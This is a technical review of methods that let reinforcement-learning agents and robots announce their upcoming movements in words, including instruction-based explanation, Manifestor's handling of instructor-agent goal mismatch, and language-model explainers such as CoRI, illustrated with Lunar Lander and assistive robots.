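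A description of movement may be useful to an agent with different controls. A machine without a left engine can't follow the instruction "fire the left engine", but it may still be able to fall to the left. In *A Study on Application of Instruction-based Behavior Explanation for Teaching*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017) used IBE's announcements as instructions for agents with different sets of actions. They compared these announcements with instructions that named actions and with abstract instructions from a human trainer. They used deep reinforcement learning to link each kind of instruction to the agents' own actions. The paper's abstract does not report which kind worked best.

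Further training could still cause problems. K-means assigns every forecast to the nearest cluster, however far away, so an agent that has started to hover would receive the phrase for the most similar known movement. A developer could set a maximum distance beyond which the agent makes no announcement. The agent may also learn to approach the pad more slowly. It would then move less over 60 steps, and a descent that used to count as "left" may now count as "slightly left".

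Rebuilding the clusters from new data would deal with both problems, but it would also change the clusters' averages and scale. A movement that the agent announced as 0.4 last week might be announced as 0.7 today, and people used to the old numbers would have to learn what the new ones meant.

Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017), in *Application of Instruction-Based Behavior Explanation to a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, tested whether the learned phrases still work after the agent's policy changes. They improved IBE for agents still in training, built the explanation model with an immature agent, and checked whether it still worked after further training. According to the abstract, the results indicated that the improved method was applicable to agents under training, but the abstract gives no figures and does not describe the improvement. This is some evidence that the phrases can still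 work after further training, but it doesn't establish after how much training they still work or how often the announcements are wrong.

The first agent's maturity probably matters. 福地 later found that a successor to IBE learned the instructor's words less accurately from an agent whose training had stopped early. That agent's rocket crashed or flew off the screen so often that few of its movements matched the instructions.

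### How far ahead can the agent forecast?

Because Fukuchi and colleagues used the game's own physics engine as the predictor, their experiments did not test forecasting error. The thesis also does not address the accuracy of its predictor. A predictor that engineers build or a robot learns from data will make mistakes, and each mistake carries over into the next step of the simulation.

Suppose a predictor gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all 60 steps are right is 0.99<sup>60</sup>, or about 55%. For 100 steps it is about 37%. To get all 60 steps right nine times out of ten, the predictor would need to be right about 99.8% of the time at each step.

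This calculation is too simple. Most errors are small, and a forecast that puts the rocket slightly too far left can still lead to the right phrase. The policy may also shrink an error, because it steers both the real and simulated rockets towards the same pad. But other errors grow. For example, if the predictor misjudges when a leg touches the ground, the simulated rocket may come to rest upright while the real one tips over. Only testing IBE with an imperfect predictor would show how often the announcement would be wrong.

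A shorter horizon would reduce these errors but give people less warning. The lander receives a command every 20 milliseconds, so 60 steps cover 1.2 seconds of game time. For a later experiment, 福地 chose 100 steps as a compromise between how long the announcement stayed visible and how hard the movement was for viewers to predict. He gives their duration as five seconds, but 100 commands at that rate would take two, so the recordings presumably ran slower than the game.

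The horizon also affects what the agent learns, because it determines which stretch of movement IBE pairs with each instruction. If *n* were 200, the rocket might have time to drift left, reach the pad and settle there, and the measured change would include the landing as well as the drift the instruction referred to. An engineer who lengthened the horizon to give people more warning would therefore also change the learned meaning of "left". Fukuchi and colleagues kept the horizon fixed but point out that in human conversation, the appropriate time span for explaining a movement or interpreting an instruction depends on the context.

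If a good predictor is hard to build, one alternative is to look for the agent's future actions inside its network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained linear probes, simple models that take a network's internal activity as input, to predict which action the agent would take between one and ten steps later. The probes did only slightly better than a baseline that used the agent's observation of its surroundings. The agent did represent possible paths internally, but it was usually unclear which one it would follow. This result is for one agent, but it suggests that a network may not contain a ready-made list of the agent's next 60 actions.

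An agent could also learn to forecast its own actions directly. *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026) trains language-model agents to predict their next several actions as well as choose the current one. The training data come from successful attempts at a task, which include the actions that followed each moment, so the agent doesn't need a separate model of how the world responds. For the lander, a similar method could replace 60 rounds of simulation with a single prediction.

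An agent that learns to describe its motion only from successful attempts may predict success even when it is about to fail. For example, a rocket about to drift past the pad might confidently announce that it will land on it. IBE also favours successful descents, but only when working out what the phrases mean. It bases its forecasts on the current policy, so they include any mistakes the policy is about to make.

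A separate network could also learn to forecast failures. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains such a network to predict a language model's behavior from one example of its reasoning, including how likely the model is to give the same answer again. The training data come from running the model many times, so nobody has to label them by hand. The study doesn't cover physical movement, but a developer could run many descents with the lander, record where each one ended, and train a network to estimate the probability of each outcome. The agent could then announce that it would probably fall to the left and give the odds, which IBE cannot do. But the network would learn the behavior of only one policy and would need new data whenever the policy changed, whereas IBE only has to rerun its simulation.

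## What if the instructor wants something the agent is not trying to do?

Suppose an instructor wants the rocket to land on the left pad, but the agent earns its reward for landing on the right one. The rocket starts in the middle, and the instructor says "go left", but it flies right and lands gently. Because this descent scores well, IBE would treat it as good evidence that "go left" describes a movement to the right.

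This is a goal mismatch: the instructor wants a different outcome from the one the agent pursues. 福地 describes it by giving each of them a separate goal. The agent's goal, g<sub>agent</sub>, helps determine the reward *r*, and the instructor's goal, g<sub>human</sub>, helps determine the instruction *u*:

r = R(s, a, g<sub>agent</sub>)

u = H(s, g<sub>human</sub>)

H is the instructor's way of choosing what to say. A high reward means that the movement suited the agent's goal. It is evidence that the movement matched the instruction only if the instructor has the same goal. Methods that use reward to teach agents to follow instructions assume that the goals match, but an ordinary user who knows little about an agent's design could easily ask for something outside its current task.

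The damage depends on how the goals differ. If the agent and the instructor each pick one of three pads at random, they agree in only a third of descents. When the rocket flies right from the middle of the screen, the instructor is equally likely to be asking for any of the three movements, so the phrases lose their meaning. If the instructor always wants the pad on the opposite side, the phrases swap meanings, and a bystander who trusts them may step into the rocket's path. More descents would not help in either case, because the reward never reflects what the instructor wanted.

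### Two unknowns at once

To correct for a mismatch, the agent has to work out what the instructor wants from instructions it doesn't yet understand. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, studies this chicken-and-egg problem for machines that receive feedback in unknown signals.

In one example, a person wants a robot to reach the left end of the bar in a T-shaped maze. The robot knows only that the goal is one of the bar's two ends. After each move, the person sends a signal that means either "correct" or "incorrect", but the robot doesn't know which signal means which.

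If the robot only moves left and right along the bar, one signal follows every move to the left and the other every move to the right. The goal could be on the left, with the first signal meaning "correct", or on the right, with the first signal meaning "incorrect". Both readings fit perfectly. Moving up and down the trunk of the T reveals what the signals mean, because going up is correct for either goal, but it doesn't reveal the goal. After the robot has made all four kinds of move, only one reading fits.

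Grizou and colleagues' method tries each possible goal in turn. It labels the past signals as "correct" or "incorrect" according to that goal, then tests whether a classifier trained on all but one of the signals can predict the label of the one left out. The true goal should give the most consistent labels. The robot also chooses moves that help it tell the remaining goals apart.

The lander has a similar mirror-image problem. If an agent confuses the left and right pads and also swaps "go left" with "go right", many descents still make sense. Descents in which the instructor wants the centre pad can show which reading is correct. A rocket to the left of the centre pad receives "go right", and under both readings it must move right to reach the pad.

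### The five parts of Manifestor

Manifestor, the successor to IBE that Fukuchi and colleagues published in 2022, estimates the instructor's goal while learning the instructor's words. In his thesis, Fukuchi calls it the expected-agent model and divides it into five parts.

| Part | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | The current state | The next action |
| Predictor, T | The policy and the current state | The states and actions of the next *N* steps |
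| Translator, f | The states in a stretch of motion | A probability for each phrase |
| Instructor model, M | All the states and instructions in one descent | A probability for each goal the instructor might have |
| Evaluator, E | The states and actions in a stretch of motion | A score for how well the motion suits each goal |

An announcement needs only the policy, the predictor and the translator. The predictor simulates the policy, and the translator turns the simulated motion into probabilities, such as 80% for "go left". The instructor model and the evaluator help the translator learn.

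The translator, which replaces IBE's clusters, is a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models. It receives every state in the stretch of motion, so unlike IBE, it could in principle learn to distinguish a straight fall from a swing to the left and back, although it would still need a phrase for the swing.

The evaluator calculates how much reward the motion would have earned if the pad had been on the left, in the centre or on the right. It then converts the three totals into scores that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax:

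E(g) = exp(R<sub>g</sub>) / Σ<sub>g′</sub> exp(R<sub>g′</sub>)

Here R<sub>g</sub> is the total reward for goal *g*. For example, totals of 2, 0.75 and 0.05 points give scores of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The agent can calculate the score for the left pad even when it is flying to the right one, so it can learn from motions that served a goal it didn't have. In the actual game, the scores are probably often close to 0 or 1, because a five-point lead makes one score 148 times as large as another.

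### How the translator learns

If the agent knows the instructor's goal, it can train the translator by minimising this loss, a number that measures how far the translator is from what it should learn:

L<sub>f</sub> = −E(g<sub>human</sub>) · log f(u<sub>t</sub>)

Here f(u<sub>t</sub>) is the probability the translator gives to the instruction at time *t*, based on the motion that followed. Training can reduce the loss by raising this probability. The evaluator's score weights the example, so a motion that did little for the instructor's goal has little influence.

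Under a goal mismatch, the agent doesn't know g<sub>human</sub>. Manifestor therefore considers every possible goal and weights each one by the instructor model's estimate:

L<sub>f</sub><sup>+</sup> = −[Σ<sub>g</sub> M(g) · E(g)] · log f(u<sub>t</sub>)

Suppose the instructor says "go left", and the instructor model gives the left, centre and right pads probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A leftward motion has evaluator scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the same pads. Its weight is

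0.8 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.595

A rightward motion after the same instruction has scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and its weight is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.145

The leftward motion therefore has about four times as much influence on the meaning of "go left". This is true even if the agent was aiming for the right-hand pad, because its own goal doesn't appear in the formula.

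The rightward motion has the higher weight when the instructor says "go right" and the instructor model favours the right-hand pad to the same degree. If that motion appeared equally often with the two instructions, the translator would learn to assign "go right" a probability of 0.595 / (0.595 + 0.145), or about 80%. A program that ignored the mismatch would weight the examples by the agent's own goal. For an agent aiming right, the rightward motion would have a weight of 0.7 after either instruction, and the translator would give each phrase 50%.

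A low weight makes the translator learn little from an example, but it doesn't mark the phrase as wrong. For instance, a rocket beyond the right-hand pad always receives "go left", whichever pad the instructor wants. If the rocket keeps drifting right and leaves the screen, the examples have little weight, but "go left" is still the only instruction ever paired with that motion in that place. Because the translator's input includes the rocket's position, it might learn to announce "go left" for a rocket that is drifting right. It would avoid this mistake only if it generalised correctly from rightward motions elsewhere on the screen.

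### How the agent infers the instructor's goal

The instructor model uses the same idea in reverse. If the translator finds that a motion matches the instruction, the rocket was probably doing what the instructor wanted, so the pad that suits the motion is probably the instructor's goal. To express this as a loss, it helps to measure how far the instructor model disagrees with the evaluator:

D<sub>t</sub> = −Σ<sub>g</sub> E(g) · log M(g)

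D is small when the instructor model gives a high probability to the goals that the motion suits. The loss multiplies this disagreement by the translator's probability for the actual instruction and divides the result by a penalty term, β:

L<sub>M</sub> = f(u<sub>t</sub>) · D<sub>t</sub> / β

β = average of f(u<sub>t</sub>) × average of D<sub>t</sub>

β is negative in the thesis, which would reward the opposite of what the text describes, so this version uses its absolute value. The loss is low when D is small for the motions that match their instructions. D can be large for the other motions, because the instructor presumably didn't want them.

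Without β, the program could reduce the product, and therefore the loss, by making f or D small everywhere, without learning any connection between them. A translator that gave each of the three phrases a probability of one third could score better than one that gave the correct phrase 0.9. The instructor model could also make D small by naming whichever pad the rocket flew to, regardless of the instructions.

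Dividing by the two averages removes these advantages. For example, if two motions have translator probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and disagreements of 0.2 and 1.0, the average product is 0.14 and β is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the average loss is about 0.47. Halving both probabilities also halves β and leaves the loss at 0.47. If the disagreements are swapped, so that the motion with the higher probability also has the larger disagreement, the loss rises to about 1.53. A loss of 1 means that f and D are uncorrelated.

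### Six mappings instead of joint training

福地 found that training the translator and the instructor model at the same time was unstable and didn't converge. In principle, the two could improve together, because a better estimate of the goal gives the translator better examples, and a better translator helps identify the goal. But each starts out as a guess and learns from the other's output, so early mistakes could also reinforce each other. For example, if the instructor model confuses the left and right pads, the translator may learn swapped phrases, which then make the confusion look correct.

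He therefore split the training into three stages. In the first, a neural network called an encoder reads the states and instructions from a whole descent and sorts the descent into one of three groups. A second network, the decoder, has to reconstruct each instruction from the rocket's state and the group. It needs the group because a rocket in the middle of the screen could receive any of the three instructions, depending on which pad the instructor wants. The encoder therefore has to group descents by the pad the instructor wanted.

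This grouping is unsupervised: the program isn't given the right answers, so it can't yet determine which group belongs to which pad. There are six ways to match three groups with three pads. In the second stage, the program uses L<sub>f</sub><sup>+</sup> to train a separate translator for each mapping. In the third, it calculates the loss L<sub>M</sub> for each mapping and keeps the mapping with the lowest loss, along with its translator.

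This made training stable, but it also made the problem much easier than the one the two losses describe, because L<sub>M</sub> is only used to pick the best of six finished candidates. The number of candidates also rises to 120 for five pads and more than 3.6 million for ten, and each needs its own translator. A robot with many possible goals would need a different way to train the two parts.

### Testing the two losses

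福地 tested the method on Lunar Lander with two agents, a skilled one trained for 150 million steps and another trained for only 500,000. For each agent he recorded 3,200 descents, using half for training and half for evaluation, and chose the instructor's goal at random for every descent. Each stretch of motion covered 100 steps. He repeated the whole procedure 100 times with different random starting values.

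One test checked whether L<sub>M</sub> could pick out the mapping that estimated the instructor's goal most accurately. The other compared the translator with a reference that had learned without any mismatch, from instructions about the agent's own goal. Another version of the translator was trained as if the instructor shared the agent's goal.

| Measure | Skilled agent | Unskilled agent |
|---|---|---|
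| Comparisons in which the best mapping had a lower loss than a rival | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Average ratio of a rival's loss to the best mapping's loss | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| Manifestor's agreement with the reference | 0.870 | 0.700 |
| Agreement with the reference when the mismatch was ignored | 0.522 | 0.303 |

The first row covers 500 comparisons per agent, because each of the 100 runs compared the best mapping with its five rivals. The program chooses correctly in a run only if the best mapping beats all five. The skilled agent's 13 failed comparisons could have come from 3 to 13 runs, so the program chose correctly in between 87 and 97 of the 100 runs. For the unskilled agent, the range is 85 to 97. These are still good results, since a random choice would be right in about 17 runs.

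Ignoring a mismatch seriously reduces agreement with the reference. Picking one of the three phrases at random would agree a third of the time, so the unskilled agent's 0.303 is no better than guessing. The skilled agent's 0.522 is higher, perhaps because the rocket's position still provides some correct examples. When the rocket is far to the right, most possible goals are to its left, so the instructor usually says "go left" and the agent usually flies left, even when their goals differ.

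Manifestor did significantly better than this version with both agents. Its translator learned less from the unskilled agent, whose descents contained few motions that matched the instructions, but the choice of mapping was almost equally reliable for both agents. This is probably because the simulated instructor comments on the rocket's position, and these comments indicate where the pad is even when the rocket is about to crash.

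The agreement figures apply only if the program has already chosen the best mapping. In a complete system, runs with the wrong mapping would probably lower the average. Agreement with the reference also doesn't show that the words are used correctly. The reference learned from the same kind of instructions, so if it also announced "go left" for a rocket drifting off the right-hand side, the two translators would agree on a mistake. A separate study with people tested whether the announcements helped them predict where the rocket would land.

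### What a human instructor would change

In all of these results, the instructor is a program with three phrases. It gives an instruction 50 times a second, and the moment the instruction changes almost reveals the pad's location. A person would speak far less often, react late and take the rocket's speed into account. For example, someone might stop saying "go left" once the rocket was moving left fast enough, while it was still well to the right of the pad. 福地 suggests borrowing methods for handling imperfect human feedback from research on interactive reinforcement learning.

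Manifestor also assumes that the instructor keeps the same goal for the whole descent and that the goal is one of the three pads. The evaluator needs this list of goals to calculate a reward for each one. If an instructor wanted the rocket to land between the left and centre pads, the instructor model would have to treat that wish as one of the three listed goals. Wishes about how the rocket should fly, such as "keep it slow", would not fit the list. Manifestor therefore handles only disagreements about which of several known goals to pursue.

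Grizou and colleagues' method has a similar restriction, since the robot's list of tasks must include the one the person wants. 福地 suggests relaxing this restriction with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from their behaviour. The agent would then need to see more of the person's behaviour than a few spoken phrases, and it would have to consider many more goals. He also suggests using context. In the experiment, the instructor's goal changed at random, but a real person's goal often depends on their surroundings and what they have just been doing.

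Manifestor learns without feedback on whether the rocket followed an instruction. 福地 left feedback out to test whether the agent could work out the goal and the meaning of the words from the instructions alone. In a real application, he would use feedback heavily at first and ask for less as the instructor model improved. Feedback could correct a misread phrase, much as it corrected misread gestures in Najar and colleagues' maze. Someone who shook their head as the rocket flew right would give Manifestor direct evidence that it had misread "go left".

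### A tutor who names what the robot did

An instructor can give more informative feedback than "yes" or "no". If the instructor says "go left" and the rocket goes right, the instructor could reply, "You went right." The agent would then have a correct label for its movement, and a mismatch between its goal and the instructor's would do much less harm.

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) gave a simulated robot this kind of tutor in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. The robot has two wheels and an arm, and it receives commands made of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "watch red pillar". Whenever it achieves one of the possible goals, a second voice names that goal in the same format, even if it wasn't the one commanded. For example, if the command is "watch red pillar" but the robot stops beside a blue cone, it hears "be near blue cone".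 The robot earns the main reward only for carrying out the command, but it also gets smaller internal rewards for exploring and for encountering things it didn't expect.

The robots trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. By the end, they carried out the other 120 successfully 85.1% of the time. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed only 48 commands, they again trained on a third and succeeded on the rest 29% of the time. The larger vocabulary gave the robots more chances to learn what each word contributes to a command. The lander's three instructions offer few such chances, because each one stands for a whole movement.

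The robots learned to obey commands, and the study did not test whether they could announce their actions. But each robot learns to predict its inputs, which include the tutor's voice. When the researchers cut a fully trained robot off from its sensors after the first step, its predictions were mostly accurate, and it completed the task by relying on them. An engineer could try running such predictions before the robot moves and reading off the sentence it predicts the tutor will say. The half-trained robot would be a poor candidate, since its predictions included an object that wasn't there.

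The tutor also makes the task easier than a person would, because it is a program with an exact definition for every verb. For example, "watch" means facing an object from between 6 and 10 metres away for six steps in a row. The robot learns what the words mean from experience, but developers wrote those meanings into the tutor. A human tutor could use judgement instead of definitions, but Tinker and colleagues report that the robots needed about 60,000 trials. At ten seconds each, someone would have to watch for about 167 hours. The researchers propose giving robots some basic skills first. They would also let robots ask for clarification, since communication in the current system goes only from the tutor to the robot.

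Another of their experiments shows that reward can still change what words mean to a robot with such a tutor. The researchers swapped the conditions for success of two commands, so that to succeed at "watch magenta pillar" the robot had to be near the green pole, and vice versa. Robots succeeded at the swapped commands 51% of the time on average, ranging from 5% to 90%. In one robot the researchers examined, the internal representation of "watch magenta pillar" was at first among those of the other "watch" commands and later moved close to those of the "be near" commands. This swap was deliberate, and the robots were meant to learn it. But if an instructor's wishes and an agent's reward differed this consistently by accident, the agent could learn the wrong meanings for words in the same way.

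Corrections during a task can also teach unfamiliar words. *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (Appelgren, 2023) describes an agent that starts without the concepts behind its teacher's feedback, including adverbs such as "gently". It works out what the words refer to from how each correction relates to what has just happened, and it uses them to learn the right way to perform an action in each context. A robot that announces its actions would need words like these too, because a person nearby may care as much about how its arm will move as about where it is going.

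Manifestor treats "go left" as an arbitrary symbol and has to learn its meaning from scratch. 福地 considers giving the agent knowledge from dictionaries and large text collections one of the most promising improvements. An agent that started with the ordinary meanings of "left" and "right" would have little reason to consider the mirror-image reading, and it could make sensible first guesses about many other phrases. It would still need to learn from its instructor, since a person facing a robot may say "left" and mean the robot's right.

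## Can a pretrained language model supply the words?

A pretrained language model has learned from a vast amount of text how people use words such as "left", "hover" and "slow down", so it wouldn't need thousands of rocket descents to learn them. But that text contains nothing about the particular agent it has to describe, so a fluent sentence about a rocket may not fit what this rocket is about to do. The remaining problem is to ground the words in the agent's own motion.

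In the methods below, the policy controls the agent and a separate language model describes it. Some newer agents instead write their own plan before they act.

### A readable copy of the policy

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) give the language model a simplified copy of the policy, called a surrogate, as input. The surrogate is a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state.

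To train the tree, the program starts from a record of the agent's states and actions. It then lets the tree choose actions, checks what the original policy would have done in the states the tree reaches, adds these examples to the record and trains the tree again. The aim is to find the tree that disagrees least with the agent:

π̂ = arg min<sub>π∈Π</sub> E[L(s\*, a\*, π)]

Here Π is the set of possible trees, s\* and a\* are the recorded states and the agent's actions in them, and L is a penalty for choosing a different action. The repetition is necessary because a tree that makes one mistake may reach situations the agent never encountered. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as needing only observed states and actions, but this step works only if someone can run the policy in new states.

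When a person asks about an action, the program follows the tree's questions from the top down to that action, and the answers form the decision path. The program uses templates to turn each answer into a sentence such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", then puts these sentences into a prompt with a description of the task and a few sample explanations. The language model then writes an explanation of the action.

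The main test was a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents follow either a "search" strategy, exploring every room before doing anything else, or a "rescue" strategy, dealing with rubble and victims as they find them. If the engineer's decision path checks only whether rooms have been explored, even though rubble is in view, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring.

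Some moments are ambiguous because both strategies lead to the same action now but different ones later. The researchers checked by hand how often GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy at such moments. They also tested agents that walked a fixed route and ignored their surroundings. For comparison, they replaced the decision path with recorded examples of the agent's behaviour, or gave GPT-4 no information about what the agent did.

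| Agent's actual strategy | With the decision path | With recorded examples | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moments | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moments | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the decision path, GPT-4 usually described the agent as rescuing people, whatever it was really doing. Its descriptions defaulted to what a sensible agent would do in this task. The same default would be dangerous for the lander, because a language model with knowledge of the game would probably write that the rocket is about to land on the pad even when it is about to drift past.

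The language models in these tests date from 2023 or earlier, and a newer one might make better use of the recorded examples. But no model could reliably identify the strategy at an ambiguous moment without information about the agent's behaviour, because both strategies produce the same action then.

The decision path was less useful for finding out where the agent was going. When a searching agent was still more than one step from its destination, the explanations named its strategy 90% of the time but the right room only 25% of the time. Each percentage comes from just 20 explanations.

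In a larger comparison, another language model ranked the explanations for correctness, using reference explanations generated from the agents' known strategies. Explanations based on the decision path ranked first in nearly every combination of task and language model. One exception was GPT-4 on Pacman, where explanations written without any information about the agent's behaviour ranked first 40% of the time, compared with 32% for those based on the decision path. Perhaps Pacman is famous enough for GPT-4 to produce good explanations without that information.

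### Invented details

Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. The model produced far fewer when given decision paths than when given recorded examples or no information. Recorded examples sometimes led to more hallucinations than no information did, apparently because the model made fewer claims when it had less information.

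The number of hallucinations had no significant correlation with how well the language model predicted the agent's next action. An explanation could invent rubble in a distant room and still give the right next move, or contain only true statements and miss the agent's strategy. In a study with 29 people, participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained hallucinations, so developers can't rely on listeners to catch them.

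The tree can also choose a different action from the agent's policy. The two matched 83% to 100% of the time in the search-and-rescue task, but only 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a game of finding objects on a grid. When they disagree, the program gives no explanation, to avoid explaining the wrong action. This leaves up to a quarter of actions unexplained, which may well include the agent's more surprising moves. Even when the two agree, the policy may have chosen the action for other reasons.

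All the agents in these tests followed strategies the researchers had written by hand, so that there would be correct explanations for comparison. The method should work with a policy learned by reinforcement learning, but the tests don't show how well a tree would imitate such a policy.

### From one action to a stretch of motion

To announce what an agent is about to do, a language model has to predict the agent's next action as well as explain its current one. In a further test, GPT-4 read its own explanation and predicted the next action. With the decision path, it was right 80% to 95% of the time in most situations. But when a rescue agent was about to reach its immediate goal, accuracy with the path fell to 40%, compared with 75% with recorded examples. The path contains only the questions that led to the current action, which give little information about what the agent will do afterwards.

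For the lander, even a perfect prediction of the next action would cover only 20 milliseconds. A decision path for the lander might combine conditions such as "the tilt is above 0.1" and "the sideways speed is below −0.3" with the action "fire the right engine". To turn this into "fall to the left", the language model would itself have to predict the lander's motion over the next 60 steps. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to work better for high-level behaviour, such as going to the kitchen, than for sequences of velocity commands.

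Giving the model more recordings of past behaviour would not solve this either. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), a language model read descriptions of 50 episodes and summarised the agent's whole policy. According to one summary, an agent with a narrow field of view walked forward until it met an obstacle, then turned and followed the wall on its right. Someone standing in the agent's way can't tell from such a summary whether it will turn in the next few seconds.

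### Drawing the plan on a picture

*CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) starts from the robot's planned movement instead of its policy. The system is for robots that touch people while helping them wash, shave or eat. Its inputs are a camera image of the person and the planned movement, given as a list of points in space. Each point has a time, a speed, the intended force, and whether the gripper is open or closed.

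CoRI first finds the person's joints and facial features in the image, labels them and blurs the face. It then cuts the plan into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, a force starts or stops, or the robot pauses for more than two seconds. For each segment, it draws the planned path on a faded copy of the image. Coloured squares mark its start and end, shades of green show the speed, and the colour of the connecting lines shows the force.

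A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, describes the scene and guesses what the object in the gripper is for. It then receives the drawing of each segment of the movement, a close-up, the underlying numbers and the name of the nearest body part. It answers a series of questions about position, speed and force before describing the segment. After the last segment, it also infers the purpose of the whole movement and what the person needs to do. Finally, another language model turns all this into one spoken sentence per segment.

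In one example, the robot wipes a person's forearm with a towel. Although nobody had told the system that the task was washing, CoRI announces that it will move to the left wrist, slow down on the way and begin a gentle clean, and it asks the person to keep the arm still. The robot finishes this first announcement before it moves, and it is halfway through each later one when the next segment begins.

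The researchers designed a motion planner for each task rather than training the robot by reinforcement learning, so the complete path existed before the robot moved. Wang and colleagues state that CoRI does not yet support policies that choose their actions one moment at a time, whether trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation, partly because the language models take too long to respond. The towel movement has three segments and needs five queries: one about the scene, one for each segment and one to write the sentences. The lander would finish its next 60 steps in 1.2 seconds, which leaves little time for such queries.

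They suggest using models that run on local computers and simulating the policy in parallel. The simulation would serve the same purpose as the predictor in Instruction-based Behavior Explanation (IBE). CoRI's rules for dividing a plan into segments would probably produce only one segment for the lander, since it has no gripper and rarely pauses. A developer would have to choose other events to mark the segments, such as a change of direction or a leg touching the ground.

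### How accurate are CoRI's sentences?

To measure accuracy, the researchers wrote a reference paragraph for each segment, covering everything that CoRI could correctly announce. A separate language model estimated the probability that each announcement followed from the paragraph. The average was 0.95 for all three tasks. A baseline that only named the body part nearest the end of the segment scored between 0.69 and 0.88, and summaries of the reference paragraphs scored between 0.96 and 0.98.

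This score penalises false statements but not omissions, so a short, vague sentence can do well. The reference paragraphs also include alternatives such as "cleaning/freshening/caring", which allow for many different wordings.

The towel example contains one such error. In the last segment, the robot lifts the towel from the elbow and returns to its starting position above the person's lap. The nearest body part is the left wrist, 16.3 centimetres away from that position. CoRI announced that the robot was moving "back to your left wrist". The vision-language model had received the distance, but its description mentioned only a movement "towards the left wrist". The next model, which did not receive the distance, changed this into a return to the wrist itself. The announcement correctly added that the robot would not touch the person, so the mistake was probably harmless. If the robot were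 holding a razor or a hot spoon, a similar mistake might lead someone to pull their hand away from a place the robot was never going to reach, and perhaps into its path.

Other participants heard different descriptions of the same planned movement. One was correctly told that the towel would move safely above the lap, and another was told that it would move away diagonally. This variation makes the system hard to test, because a developer who has checked one sentence doesn't know what the next person will hear.

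### Narrating a forecast

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) shows how a language model could describe a forecast when the robot has no finished plan. The robot's policy proposes several short plans for picking up an object. A predictor trained on the robot's past successes and failures simulates the outcome of each plan, and a language model describes the outcomes. The system then chooses the plan whose outcome best fits the user's request. For example, if the user wants the robot to serve a cup of water to a guest, it should reject a plan that puts the gripper inside the cup.

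The predictor represents future states as lists of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers added a layer that converts the numbers into a form the language model can process. They trained the layer and the language model together on descriptions of the robot's behaviour. This design closely resembles Manifestor's, which also separates the predictor from the translator, but here the translator can write whole sentences.

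Choosing plans in this way improved the robot's performance by over 30%. It also beat, by about 40%, methods in which the language model had to predict the outcomes itself. These results support using a separate predictor to make the forecast, but they are only indirect evidence that the narrations were accurate. The policy had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the system used the narrations to select plans, not to warn anyone. The language model describes the outcome before the robot moves, so an engineer could also display the chosen plan's narration as an announcement.

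Data about the robot's body can make descriptions more specific. In *Proprioception Enhances Vision Language Model in Generating Captions and Subtask Segmentations* (2025), a vision-language model described robots opening doors and moving objects. When it also received the joint angles and the gripper's position, its captions grew from about 25 to 35 words and included details such as direction. It still had difficulty with fine-grained tasks. These captions describe recorded movements, but a program could supply simulated joint angles in the same form.

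*NarrativeFlow* (Kobayashi, Seno and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended descriptions of movement to train a robot. A language model compares a picture from before a task with one from the end and writes several captions about what changed, such as the robot's pose or the position of an object. Like the state change in IBE, these captions describe the combined result of many commands. They help another network learn to generate movements from instructions, but the finished system doesn't need or display them. To announce a result this way before acting, a robot would need a reliable picture of how the scene would look afterwards.

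### Where the hand-written vocabulary returns

These methods have no fixed list of output phrases, but developers still write much of the input text. In the search-and-rescue task, they wrote a name for every feature of the state and a template for every answer in the decision path. They also had to explain in the prompt that larger *y* values lie further south and that rubble does not block the agents, because the language models' output tended to imply the opposite. The prompt included a sample explanation for each of the three strategies in the test, which indicated what kinds of strategy to expect.

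CoRI's prompts go further by requiring the exact names of body parts, explaining that "left" always means the person's left, and defining a notable change in speed as more than a factor of two. In the towel example, the vision-language model still described a drop from 3 to 2 centimetres per second as notable, so it evidently doesn't follow a rule in a prompt as reliably as code would.

Even so, naming the inputs is much less work than writing a rule for every movement. For the lander, a developer would have to explain the eight state numbers and four actions only once. The language model could then combine these terms to describe hovering, spinning or sliding along the ground, even though nobody had written phrases for them. The developer would still decide how much detail to include and how far ahead to look.

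A language model can sometimes work out the names of objects without being told. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a model received records of simple games in which numbers stood for objects. In most runs of a game about unlocking a door, it correctly inferred which numbers meant a key, an open door and a closed door. Its one systematic error was to treat the agent's position marker as a door or a fixed object. An announcement based on that error could describe the surroundings accurately but leave out the agent's movement.

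Fixed phrases can also come from training data. *CLAW* (2026) generates labelled examples for training robots to move in response to language. Its descriptions come from templates, with a list of interchangeable verbs for each of 25 types of motion. This makes the labels accurate and reproducible. But a model that learned to describe motion only from such data might have no words for a movement outside the 25 types, even if it could say "walk forward" in many ways.

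### Ordinary words or one instructor's words

IBE and Manifestor need an instructor's comments on many descents, and Manifestor used 1,600 per agent to learn its three phrases. A pretrained language model can start with no instructor and a handful of examples, though fitting a decision tree or a predictor takes many runs of the agent. If the policy is trained further, the tree must be refitted, but a language model that describes simulated motion needs no change as long as the simulation uses the current policy.

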